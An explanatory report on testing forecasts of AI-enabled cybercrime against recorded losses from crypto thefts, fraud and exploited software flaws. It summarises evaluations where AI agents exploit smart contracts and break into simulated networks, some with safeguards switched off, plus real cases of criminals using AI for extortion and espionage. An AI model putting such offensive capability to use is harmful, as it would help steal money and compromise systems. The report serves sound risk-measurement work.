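# Testing AI misuse forecasts against recorded losses from theft, fraud and software exploitation

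## What is being tested, and which records can test it

For several years government agencies, AI companies and security firms have predicted that criminals who use AI will steal more money and break into more computers. They base this mostly on controlled tests, in which AI systems have improved quickly. The predictions can also be checked against records of crime, such as public ledgers of stolen cryptocurrency, complaints to the police, insurance claims and lists of the software flaws that attackers have used.

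AI models have improved steeply on hacking tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models, gives them hacking tasks and measures each task by the time a human expert needs for it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November 2025 estimate (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). On deception, the *International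 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments on influence and manipulation.

Sources disagree on whether crime has followed. Interpol blames AI for a surge of cybercrime in Africa in which losses doubled, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol*. CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, referring to software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI has not yet fundamentally changed cybercrime. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a position between these, arguing that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and open to more people.

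Some of this disagreement is about what to count. AI could play a part in 84% of ransomware attacks even if the number of attacks had not changed.

### Forecasts, gains and losses

A misuse forecast is a prediction that people using AI will cause a stated amount or growth of harm by a stated date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came close to making one in January 2024, when it judged that AI would almost certainly raise the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, but it did not say by how much. A later NCSC assessment extends the outlook to 2027, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends it to 2028. The agency has also become more specific about how attackers would use AI. It expects that by 2028 they will likely use it to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber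 Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

Forecasts like these usually rest on a capability gain, meaning an improvement in what an AI system can do, as measured in a controlled test. Uplift is a different quantity. It is the extra harm an attacker can do with AI compared with the same attacker without it, and estimating it takes some model of how attacks produce harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply four factors to get expected damage per year:

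expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a gang makes 20 attempts a year, succeeds in 5% of them and gains $50,000 from each success. It can expect one success a year, worth $50,000. If AI lets the gang make 40 attempts and succeed in 6% of them, it can expect 2.4 successes worth $120,000, so the uplift is $70,000 a year. Murray and colleagues call the extra attempts "volume uplift" and the higher success rate "efficacy uplift". They add "target uplift" for the ability to go after richer or better defended victims. AI may also increase the number of attackers by drawing in newcomers. Murray and colleagues had experts estimate how each factor changes with benchmark scores, so their results are also forecasts. They acknowledge that a capability score is "an imperfect proxy" for risk.

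A realised loss is money or other value that somebody took from a victim. *AI Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes one from the files of the cyber insurer Coalition. An employee joined a video call with a deepfake of the parent company's chief executive, heard about a confidential acquisition, signed a fake non-disclosure agreement and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. The law firm supposedly handling the deal did not exist.

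Laboratory thefts are also reported in dollars, so they are easy to confuse with real losses. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, collected 405 blockchain programs that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each program, they made a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. They then gave an AI agent the program's source code, a starting balance and an hour to write a script that would increase that balance. They valued any gain in dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Together, ten models robbed 207 of the programs, for a simulated total of $550.1 million.

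The $550.1 million in the experiment was taken only in simulation. The original thieves had taken the owners' money earlier, and a record of real thefts already includes those events. Because the researchers chose programs they knew were vulnerable, they decline to say what profit an attacker would have made. On the newer cases, the simulated takings doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, a roughly 600-fold increase. Real thefts could not grow that fast for long, because thieves cannot take more than the programs hold.

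A smaller experiment by the same group shows how simulated and realised losses can differ. The agents searched 2,849 recently deployed programs with no known flaws and found two they could steal from, for a simulated $3,694. In reality, an anonymous well-meaning hacker emptied one of the two and returned the money to its owners. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000, the only realised loss. Nothing in the account indicates that the attacker used AI.

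### Five links from capability to recorded loss

Between a test result and a line in a crime report, five things have to happen.

1. A model has the ability. Benchmarks and simulated networks measure this link and very little else.

2. An attacker gets access to it. AISI ran the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not describe what a member of the public can get them to do. Restrictions on the best models may only buy time, however. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed on hacking tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

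3. The attacker adopts it. RUSI's commentary argues that most criminals stay with whatever already pays and change their methods when income falls, and that a new tool alone is a weak reason to switch. Talk about AI is also poor evidence of use. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground, cites earlier work on 160 forum threads in which people discussed AI tools at length but had very little success in adopting the ones built specially for crime.

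4. The attack succeeds against a defended target. The Zero Energy simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out. AISI says plainly of its earlier tests that they do not show how the capability would fare against defended, real-world systems. Defenders can use the same models, too.

5. A loss follows, and somebody records it. Breaking in is not yet getting paid. When the ransomware gang Cl0p used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, there were signs that the gang struggled to handle so many, according to RUSI. After that a victim has to notice the loss and report it to someone who keeps count.

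A loss series counts realised losses or harmful incidents by the same rules over successive periods. Losses come at the end of the chain, so the series tests all five links at once. It is especially useful because it measures harm, which is what the forecasts are about. However, a flat series does not show which link failed to pass on the gain.

In another invented example, AI doubles the takings of the one in ten criminals who use it, so total losses rise by only 10%. Over the same period, the share of losses that victims report falls from 20% to 18%. Recorded losses therefore fall by 1%, and anyone looking at them alone would conclude that AI had done nothing. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a publicity campaign that encourages victims to come forward would raise recorded losses even if crime had not changed.

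If losses stay flat, the reason matters. Attackers may be unable to get the best models, which would be an argument for keeping the restrictions. But criminals may instead be slow to change their habits, in which case the harm may only be delayed.

### How the three kinds of record come to exist

Thefts from blockchains are the most visible. A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that holds and moves funds automatically. Lending, trading and similar services built from smart contracts are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. Xiao and colleagues compare these services to PayPal's, except that the source code is public and no human approves the payments. A thief who finds a mistake in the code can send the contract a transaction that triggers the mistake and makes the contract pay out. In November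 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a currency-trading application, by exploiting an error in how its code rounded numbers.

Such a theft is called an on-chain exploit. The ledger publicly records the time, amount and receiving address, so the record does not depend on a victim reporting the theft. However, the ledger does not label transactions as thefts, so security firms and volunteers decide which ones were and assign a dollar value to the stolen coins. The address does not show who owns it or what tools the owner used. Much cryptocurrency theft also requires no faulty code, such as when a thief tricks an employee into handing over the key to a wallet.

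Fraud complaints begin when someone notices that money is gone. In the United States, victims can report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or the Federal Trade Commission, which both publish yearly totals. In Britain, police collect reports from the public, while the trade body UK Finance compiles figures from banks and payment firms. Insurers also hold records of claims. The deepfake victim in Woods's account approved the transfer personally, so it would have looked like an ordinary payment to the bank. It was recorded because the company worked out what had happened and made a claim. Many victims never realise what happened, are too embarrassed to report it, or think reporting is pointless. Those who do report may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic.

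Vulnerability catalogues record software flaws and contain no financial figures. When someone finds a flaw that an attacker could use, an authorised organisation (often the software's maker) can give it an identifier under the international Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures scheme. The resulting entry is known as a CVE, and the one for the MOVEit flaw, for example, is CVE-2023-34362. Publishing the entry makes the flaw public, which is called disclosure. Ideally, a repair comes out at the same time.

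Exploitation means that an attacker has used the flaw against a real victim, and for most CVEs nobody has seen evidence of that. The US agency CISA therefore keeps a separate, much shorter list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and the company VulnCheck keeps another under the same name. Exploitation can come before disclosure, as it did with MOVEit, or after it, when attackers read the published entry and look for people who have not installed the fix. Tech Monitor reports that the interval between disclosure and exploitation is already short and that the NCSC, in its outlook to 2027, expects AI to shorten it further.

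The two counts measure different steps in the chain. A rise in disclosed flaws may mean only that defenders have started using AI to look for them, whereas an entry in a KEV list shows that at least one real attack used the flaw. Neither count measures damage. The MOVEit flaw is a single entry in both, although its exploitation had a thousand or more victims.

### Early signs and late signs

A child coughing at nursery on Monday is a leading indicator of parents missing work the following week. It gives useful warning, but many coughs come to nothing. The employer's tally of sick days is a lagging indicator. It is reliable, but it rises only once people are ill, which is too late to arrange cover.

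Benchmark scores are leading indicators of AI misuse, and reported losses are lagging ones. Lists of exploited flaws fall in between, because by the time a flaw is listed an attack has happened, but the losses may not have been reported yet. The practical reason for building loss series is to find out how often losses have followed the earlier indicators, and so how far to trust those indicators.

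AI laboratories need the answer when they decide whether to restrict a model. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold by capability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. Restricting a model burdens legitimate users, including defenders, and loss data are one of the few ways to find out what the restriction prevents. Regulators have a similar interest. Murray and colleagues suggest that regulators define risk thresholds by expected harm, which would be hard to do credibly without records of actual harm to calibrate against.

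Insurers have to set next year's premiums from past claims. Woods stresses that AI's effect varies by type of cybercrime, so a single figure for all cybercrime would misprice most policies. According to the summary of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but the summary does not specify what they should spend money on. A firm will spend on faster repairs if it expects AI to find new flaws in its software, or on checking payment instructions if it expects more deepfakes of its executives. Few firms can afford to do both thoroughly.

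## Stating a forecast so that loss data can contradict it

Xiao and colleagues end their account of the blockchain experiments by predicting that, as costs fall, attackers will use more AI agents to probe any code that lies on the way to valuable assets. This may well be true, but no record of losses could show it to be false, because "more" could mean two agents instead of one, nobody outside the gangs can count the agents, and the prediction has no date.

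To make it testable, a forecaster has to fill in seven things. The table does so with invented numbers.

| Part of the forecast | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Population at risk | Smart contracts on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base |
| Harm counted | Thefts of $10,000 or more that use a flaw in a contract's code (no stolen keys, no tricked employees) |
| Data source | DeFiHackLabs, a community collection of reproduced attacks, as it stands on 30 June 2028 |
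| Date | Calendar year 2027, against 2025 |
| Predicted size | Three times as many thefts, with an 80% interval of two to five times |
| Assumed adoption lag | Criminals use a capable model at scale six months after its public release |
| Result that would count against it | Fewer than 1.5 times as many thefts |

The population a forecast covers matters because it can grow. If people put three times as much money into smart contracts by 2027, thefts might triple even if AI had no effect. A careful forecaster would predict thefts per billion dollars held, or at least say how much they expect the amount held to grow.

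The rewritten version counts thefts rather than dollars because a few enormous thefts dominate the dollar total. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the thief's profit in 539 real attacks since 2020, with a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. The largest attack made $513 million, nearly half of the $1.1 billion total, so that one theft could have determined whether a forecast in dollars was right.

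An 80% interval is a range that should contain the true figure eight times in ten. Even a very good forecaster will miss the other two times, so growth of 1.9 times would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The last row therefore sets a lower threshold, which the forecaster has to write down before the data come in.

Adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available and criminals using it at scale. It is the easiest part of a forecast to abuse, because a forecaster can excuse almost any failed prediction by saying criminals need another year.

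### SCONE-bench and a prediction in dollars

SCONE-bench, compiled by Xiao and colleagues, is a collection of 405 smart contracts that attackers have robbed. Its scores are in dollars, which makes it a tempting starting point for a loss forecast.

The overall total of $550.1 million includes older thefts whose public write-ups may have been in the models' training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves exploited after the training data ended (June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, March 2025 for the other models). In simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34, for at most $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2% of these contracts, for $5,000.

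The success rate rose about 28-fold while total takings rose 920-fold, so the average amount taken per success grew about 33-fold. Some of this growth came from skill. On a contract called FPC, for example, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by exploiting the same flaw in other pools of money as well.

Exploitation looked much less profitable when the agents had to find their own targets. Running GPT-5 once over the 2,849 recent contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of only $109 for each of the two flaws it found.

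OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test built from 117 flaws found in 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, against 33.3% for GPT-5, released just over six months earlier. The score is hard to turn into a loss forecast because it cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise by only another factor of 1.4. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, concluded that at least four of the flaws that EVMbench rates as severe cannot be exploited. It also thinks the models probably saw many of the audit reports in training.

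Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 12 contracts with thefts that came to light after 1 January 2026. In simulation, it stole $35 million from the 12 contracts, taking money from every one. This was about 75% more than the next best model took. They estimate that the simulated amount stolen doubled every 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 and every 1.1 months for the earlier models, compared with 1.3 months in the original report. Because Mythos Preview already stole from every contract in this set, a better model could raise the total only by taking more from each.

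Suppose, for illustration, that AI causes $0.1 million of theft a month at the start, and that real losses double whenever the benchmark total does. Pass-through is the share of a capability gain that appears as a change in realised loss, and here it is 100%.

monthly loss = $0.1 million × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 1.3 months, AI causes about $35 million of theft in month 11 and about $100 million in month 13. The match with Mythos Preview's $35 million is a coincidence. Small changes to the assumptions change these figures greatly.

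| Assumption | AI-caused theft in month 11 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.3 months, full pass-through, no lag | $35 million |
| Doubling every 1.1 months | $102 million |
| Doubling every 0.7 months | $5.4 billion |
| Losses double half as often as the benchmark total | $1.9 million |
| Criminals start six months late | $1.4 million |

A forecaster who leaves these choices open can claim that any result between $1.4 million and $5.4 billion fits the forecast. The six-month lag alone makes the prediction about 24 times smaller.

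With the assumptions fixed, the prediction is at least bold. The $1.1 billion that Huang and colleagues counted averages very roughly $15 million a month, so another $35 million would more than triple the losses in an average month. But a single theft the size of the Balancer attack would also more than triple them, whether or not AI was involved.

### Why thefts may not follow the curve

Losses cannot follow the 1.3-month curve indefinitely. OpenAI estimates that smart contracts hold more than $100 billion in assets, and on that curve thieves would be stealing that much every month by month 26. Well before then, they would run short of rich contracts with flaws. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between an attack's complexity and its takings, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held that day. An agent that learns to exploit harder bugs therefore does not earn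 more unless those bugs are in richer contracts, which tend to get the most scrutiny.

The choice of targets probably matters more in the short run, because every contract in SCONE-bench was known to be vulnerable, while hardly any of the recent contracts proved vulnerable.

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) also gave agents less help than usual. The agents had no hints and had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The test used 22 contracts that thieves had robbed after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the models to have read about the thefts. No agent completed a theft in 110 attempts. In a separate test, the best agent found 65% of the flaws.

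The score of zero out of 110 is hard to reconcile with 19 out of 34, because the models that scored zero were of the same generation or newer. The difference in set-up probably explains much of the gap. SCONE-bench gives the model a starting balance of a million units of the blockchain's currency, and its published scores allow eight tries per contract. Real thieves can try as often as they like, but they have to find their own money and targets. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, later got a perfect score under the more generous rules, but nobody seems to have tested it under Peng's.

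Competition between attackers also limits the total. Attackers can usually exploit a flaw only once, so ten gangs running the same model over the same contracts will not steal ten times as much as one gang. Other people also found both flaws the agents found in recent contracts. The amount available also changes over time. The flaw the well-meaning hacker used was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June.

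Patching may help less than people hope. Developers can repair a contract in place only if they built it to be upgradeable, which was true of 153 of the 541 cases in Huang and colleagues' collection. AI agents are also worse at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The best one scored 23.4% at fixing and 43.7% at exploiting. For most contracts, an AI check is therefore most useful before anyone puts money in.

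The trend also depends heavily on two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, which account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 contracts account for about $0.4 million. The doubling time therefore largely reflects which models could rob those two contracts and how much they took.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

The doubling curve links a test score directly to a loss. Quantitative risk models are meant to describe the steps in between. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack using four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. Their most detailed example is a ten-person ransomware gang that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, steals their data and locks their files.

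The forecast's baseline assumes that AI gives criminals no real help. Of about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger operators, about 10 meet the forecast's criteria for size, victims and methods. There are three estimates of attempts per year: 150 based on the gang's working capacity, 350 based on past attacks, and 400 based on how often a gang needs a payout to stay motivated. The forecast uses 200.

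For the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and multiply:

- getting in, 60%
- running malicious code, 50%
- gaining administrator rights, 70%
- finding the valuable systems, 85%
- spreading through the network, 65%
- collecting data, 90%
- keeping contact with the malware, 90%
- sending the data out, 85%
- locking the files, 80%

The product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, most of it for recovery. The ransom averages only $165,000 because about 70% of victims pay nothing. Multiplying 10 gangs by 200 attempts each, 6.4% and $0.8 million gives losses of $102 million a year.

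No data link these numbers to benchmark scores, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the effect of AI. They used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Nine cybersecurity experts each faced about 50 questions on this one scenario. For each question, they gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. Repeating the study for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered those questions in the role of five invented specialists.

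A computer then draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many thousands of times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

For the ransomware gang with the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers give annual losses between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), with a most likely value of about $103 million. For an AI that can do every task in the benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. These figures are not directly comparable with the $102 million, which comes from a single multiplication with no simulation. The human panel expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

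Murray and colleagues rightly say that nobody should read the results as a forecast. The model contains benchmark scores but no dates, and it assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not react. Even with a date attached, a range whose top is 200 times its bottom would be consistent with almost any loss record. The individual numbers are more useful because someone could check them. An incident-response firm might know whether gangs really gain administrator rights 70% of the time, and whether that has changed since 2024.

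*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for risk models that can use that sort of evidence. It argues that AI companies' risk thresholds mostly describe what an AI model can do and have little connection to data on harm. Meta does start from an outcome, "widespread economic damage" from automated scams, but it puts no dollar figure on the damage.

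One proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones depend on which, with a probability attached to each dependence. When new evidence settles the value of one quantity, the probabilities of the others change to match. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes phishing much more effective. If it does, the chance that recorded losses jump next year is 80%, and if it does not, 20%. If losses then do not jump, the probability that AI makes phishing much more effective falls from 50% to 20%.

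The ransomware model is also a Bayesian network, but a simplified one, built to calculate forwards from benchmark scores to total loss. Its developers say it cannot answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is given that another succeeded. Jackson and colleagues stress continuous updating and a mixture of evidence, and they sketch how this might work for phishing without settling on a threshold. Their approach is better for testing forecasts because recorded losses can be used to update the probabilities. It still needs honest starting probabilities, which will often come from the same kind of expert panel.

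### Bottlenecks in the attack

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also shows how little improving a single step can achieve. If AI made getting in certain, the ransomware gang's success rate would rise only from 6.4% to 10.7%. If AI made all nine steps certain, the rate would reach 100%, an increase of less than 16-fold. Any larger increase in losses would have to come from more gangs, more attempts or bigger victims.

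In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind look for the steps where AI could matter most. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack sequences. For each stage, they asked how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs and how hard the stage is to repeat at scale. A stage that requires a lot of all three and is hard to scale is a bottleneck. They argue that AI becomes dangerous when it suddenly makes such a stage easy, because its difficulty has kept less skilled attackers out.

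They also wrote 50 new challenges covering the different stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them and none of the 12 hard ones, but that result is from March 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. Their criticism that evaluators concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws, and pay less attention to avoiding detection or keeping access to a system, has held up better. If avoiding detection and keeping access are what limit attackers, exploitation scores can rise sharply while losses hardly change.

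### If the surge does not come

Suppose recorded losses stay far below what the Delphi panel expected. Several explanations would fit, and they differ in what should happen next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI does some steps of an attack well and fails at others | A sharp rise once one model can do them all |
| Criminals cannot get the best models | A rise soon after equally strong models become freely available |
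| AI attacks pay no better than the old ones | AI use spreads first where each success is worth most, then further as costs fall |
| Criminals are slow to change | AI turns up in more and more incidents before total losses move |
| Defenders use AI too | Disclosed flaws rise much faster than exploited ones |
| Losses are rising but the records miss them | Insurance claims rise while complaints to the police stay flat |

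The evidence from 2026 weakens the first explanation most. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 41 old flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into full control of the V8 process, and no other model did this with any of them under the same conditions. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview also completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had failed each time. Epoch AI judges that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws but is less sure that it was one in finding them. The failures that Peng and colleagues recorded in March still give the first explanation some support, at least for the models of that time.

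It is harder to judge whether restricted access has held losses down. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If restricted access is the explanation, losses should start to climb soon after that. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point to evidence that counts against this explanation: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. But the comparison partly used an early version of Mythos Preview, and the finished one was much stronger.

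The argument from cost looks weaker than it did, at least for blockchains. The best agent in Huang and colleagues' test cost $2.39 per attempted theft, while the median haul from real thefts was $49,000. However, the agent started with the contract, the faulty function and the type of fault already identified. Finding these is the expensive part, and it used up nearly all the revenue in the 2025 scan. Costs are falling quickly, with Xiao and colleagues estimating that the same computing budget produced 3.4 times as many successful exploits as it had six months before.

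Some attackers adopted AI quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases rule out the idea that nobody has adopted AI, but they don't show how quickly the typical gang is adopting it.

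The defence explanation has gained some support. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed serious flaws in May 2026 at a rate 262% above their 2025 baseline, just after Anthropic had given companies Mythos Preview to check their own software. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the increase may be due as much to spending as to the model's skill. It also doesn't address the other half of the prediction, which concerns how many flaws attackers went on to use.

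## Measuring thefts from blockchains

Firms that identify thefts from public ledgers disagree more about the number of thefts than about the amount stolen. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026), from a blockchain security firm, records 67 incidents worth $764 million for the second quarter of 2026. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026), from a rival firm, records 223 incidents worth $822 million. CertiK's count is more than three times as high, but its dollar total is only 8% higher, presumably because most of the additional incidents were small.

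### Rules for building the series

The right tracker depends on the forecast. DefiLlama, a data site for decentralised finance, counts attacks on crypto projects. The security firm PeckShield publishes a monthly tally of major hacks, and Chainalysis, which traces stolen funds, publishes a yearly crime report. CertiK has the broadest coverage, with categories for phishing, scams and physical attacks.

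The differences can be very large. For January 2026, Halborn's *Month in Review* (2026) gives about $86 million for seven major hacks and separately mentions the largest-ever deception of an individual crypto owner. CertiK's total for the same month is $411 million, even after subtracting recovered funds. That one person's loss probably accounts for most of the gap.

The thefts included in the series should match what the forecaster predicted. A series used to test a forecast about AI finding bugs should exclude thefts of private keys (the secret numbers that authorise transfers) and thefts made by tricking the keys' owners, but the tricks should be included when testing a forecast about AI-written phishing.

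The trackers' own labels are not a reliable way to sort thefts by cause. In October 2026 CertiK put $6.41 billion under "Exploit", nearly all of it from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, through which the attacker submitted unauthorised withdrawals (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). Anyone who took the "Exploit" category to mean flaws in smart contracts would have wrongly counted the Binance theft as one.

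Some recorded crypto thefts barely involve a blockchain. In November thieves took about $133 million from the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa and swapped the proceeds into the cryptocurrencies Ether and Monero (CoinLab, *PeckShield*, 2026). *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the bank described unauthorised transfers from its own bank account. Both PeckShield and CertiK count it as the month's largest crypto theft. If laundering money through a blockchain is enough to qualify, many ordinary bank frauds should be counted too.

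Counting thefts requires a rule for what qualifies as a single theft. The security firm SlowMist lists as one event an attack on Predict.fun, a prediction market, in which someone drained $397,708 from 29 customers' wallets in two waves, five days apart. Counting it as two events or 29 would also be defensible.

The next choice is which price to use for the stolen coins. The Binance thieves took about 18,270 bitcoin, worth $1.42 billion at the time, according to figures from the tracing firm Elliptic in 品傳媒's *CertiK：2026年加密貨幣駭損達92億美元創紀錄 10月單月65億美元* (2026). At CoinLab's early December price of about $61,000, the same coins were worth $1.11 billion. A series should therefore use the price on the day of the theft and never update it. Obscure tokens are harder to value, because a thief who tries to sell a large holding may get far less than the quoted price. Reported losses can also be wrong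 because they include everything the project held, not just what was stolen. Beyer (2026) removed or corrected such entries in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*.

Loss totals also depend on whether they include money that is later returned. In September a software error let thieves take about $320 million in bitcoin from Liquid Network, and after negotiations they returned $285 million, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). The $320 million measures what attackers can do, while the $35 million they kept measures lasting harm. CertiK publishes both kinds of total. Its lower, "adjusted" total subtracts frozen funds as well as returned ones, although frozen money may take a long time to reach its owner. Binance's promise to cover its customers' losses moves the loss to the company without reducing it.

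A forecast about attackers should use the gross figure, which is also more stable than the adjusted one. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reported on 19 October that adjusted losses had risen 10.9% between the second and third quarters, in a tally that was evidently CertiK's. By 21 November CertiK put the rise at 21.4%, because the second-quarter figure had dropped from $791.7 million to $723.6 million while the third-quarter figure had hardly changed. The number of third-quarter incidents also fell over that month, from 268 to 255.

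Anyone testing a forecast should therefore save a copy of the data on a date fixed in advance. Using the same publication throughout also helps, because figures can differ even between publications from one company. CertiK's half-yearly report, *Hack3D* (2026), counts 344 incidents for January to June, while the monthly figures on the company's dashboard add up to 409. The report's gross loss of $1.316 billion is close to the dashboard's adjusted loss of $1.325 billion, so the two are easy to confuse.

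### The record for 2026

| Period | CertiK, gross | Another tracker, gross |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | $1.316 billion, 344 incidents | Immunefi: $972 million, 207 incidents |
| April to June | $822 million, 223 incidents | Hacken: $764 million, 67 incidents |
| July to September | $1.28 billion, 255 incidents | A second tally: $1.18 billion, 107 incidents |
| October | $6.60 billion, 96 incidents | PeckShield: $6.48 billion, 56 incidents |
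| November | $268.2 million, 63 incidents | PeckShield: $268.8 million, 64 incidents |

The first-half figure is 46.8% lower than CertiK's total for the first half of 2025, which included the theft of about $1.45 billion from Bybit, another exchange. CertiK argues that security has got worse, because losses excluding Bybit rose by about 28%. But this comparison excludes the largest theft from 2025 and keeps the largest from 2026, the $291 million theft from Kelp DAO. Without either theft, losses were $1.02 billion in both periods.

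The thefts from Kelp DAO and Drift, an exchange that lost $285 million, both happened in April. Blockport's *AI Agents Speed Up DeFi Exploits; Teams Harden Protocols* puts the month's total losses at $635 million, and these two thefts made up about nine-tenths of that. InternetUA's version of PeckShield's list roughly swaps the amounts for Kelp DAO and Drift, which is a reason to check the tracker itself where possible. DL News' *Crypto industry reels as April sees highest number of hacks ever* reports that DefiLlama counted 29 hacks in April, the most in any month so far. CertiK, however, counted 73 in April, well below its own record of 104 in January 2025.

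Gross losses rose by more than half from the second quarter to the third. In October, the Binance thieves moved about $6.3 billion across 20 blockchains in around 20 minutes. They accounted for 97.4% of the month's losses by one tally, reported in EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026). Binance froze about $3 billion.

PeckShield's and CertiK's totals for November differ by only $0.6 million. Both include the Arkéa theft, which each firm values at about $133 million, roughly half its total. Rivas calculates that CertiK's figure would be $135.2 million without it. Because both firms counted the theft, their agreement is little evidence of whether it should be counted.

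### The "hackpocalypse" dispute

After the April losses, people began arguing over whether the predicted wave of AI-driven thefts had arrived. On 27 May Manuel Aráoz, co-founder and former chief technology officer of the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, urged investors to leave DeFi altogether. Aráoz wrote that coding agents were "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities" and that smart contract security was "too asymmetric". The asymmetry is that defenders have to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* links the warning to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exchanges including Coinbase had reportedly asked to access.

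Investors were already withdrawing money from DeFi, where deposits fell from about $172 billion in mid-April to $148 billion in late May, according to Blockport. With 14% less money available to steal, losses would tend to fall even if attackers were getting better.

By July the thefts seemed to have slowed. Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) reports that Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the investment firm Dragonfly, called fears of a "hackpocalypse" a false alarm. He argued that thieves were taking fewer dollars per month than before, even counting April, and that the median theft was getting smaller from year to year.

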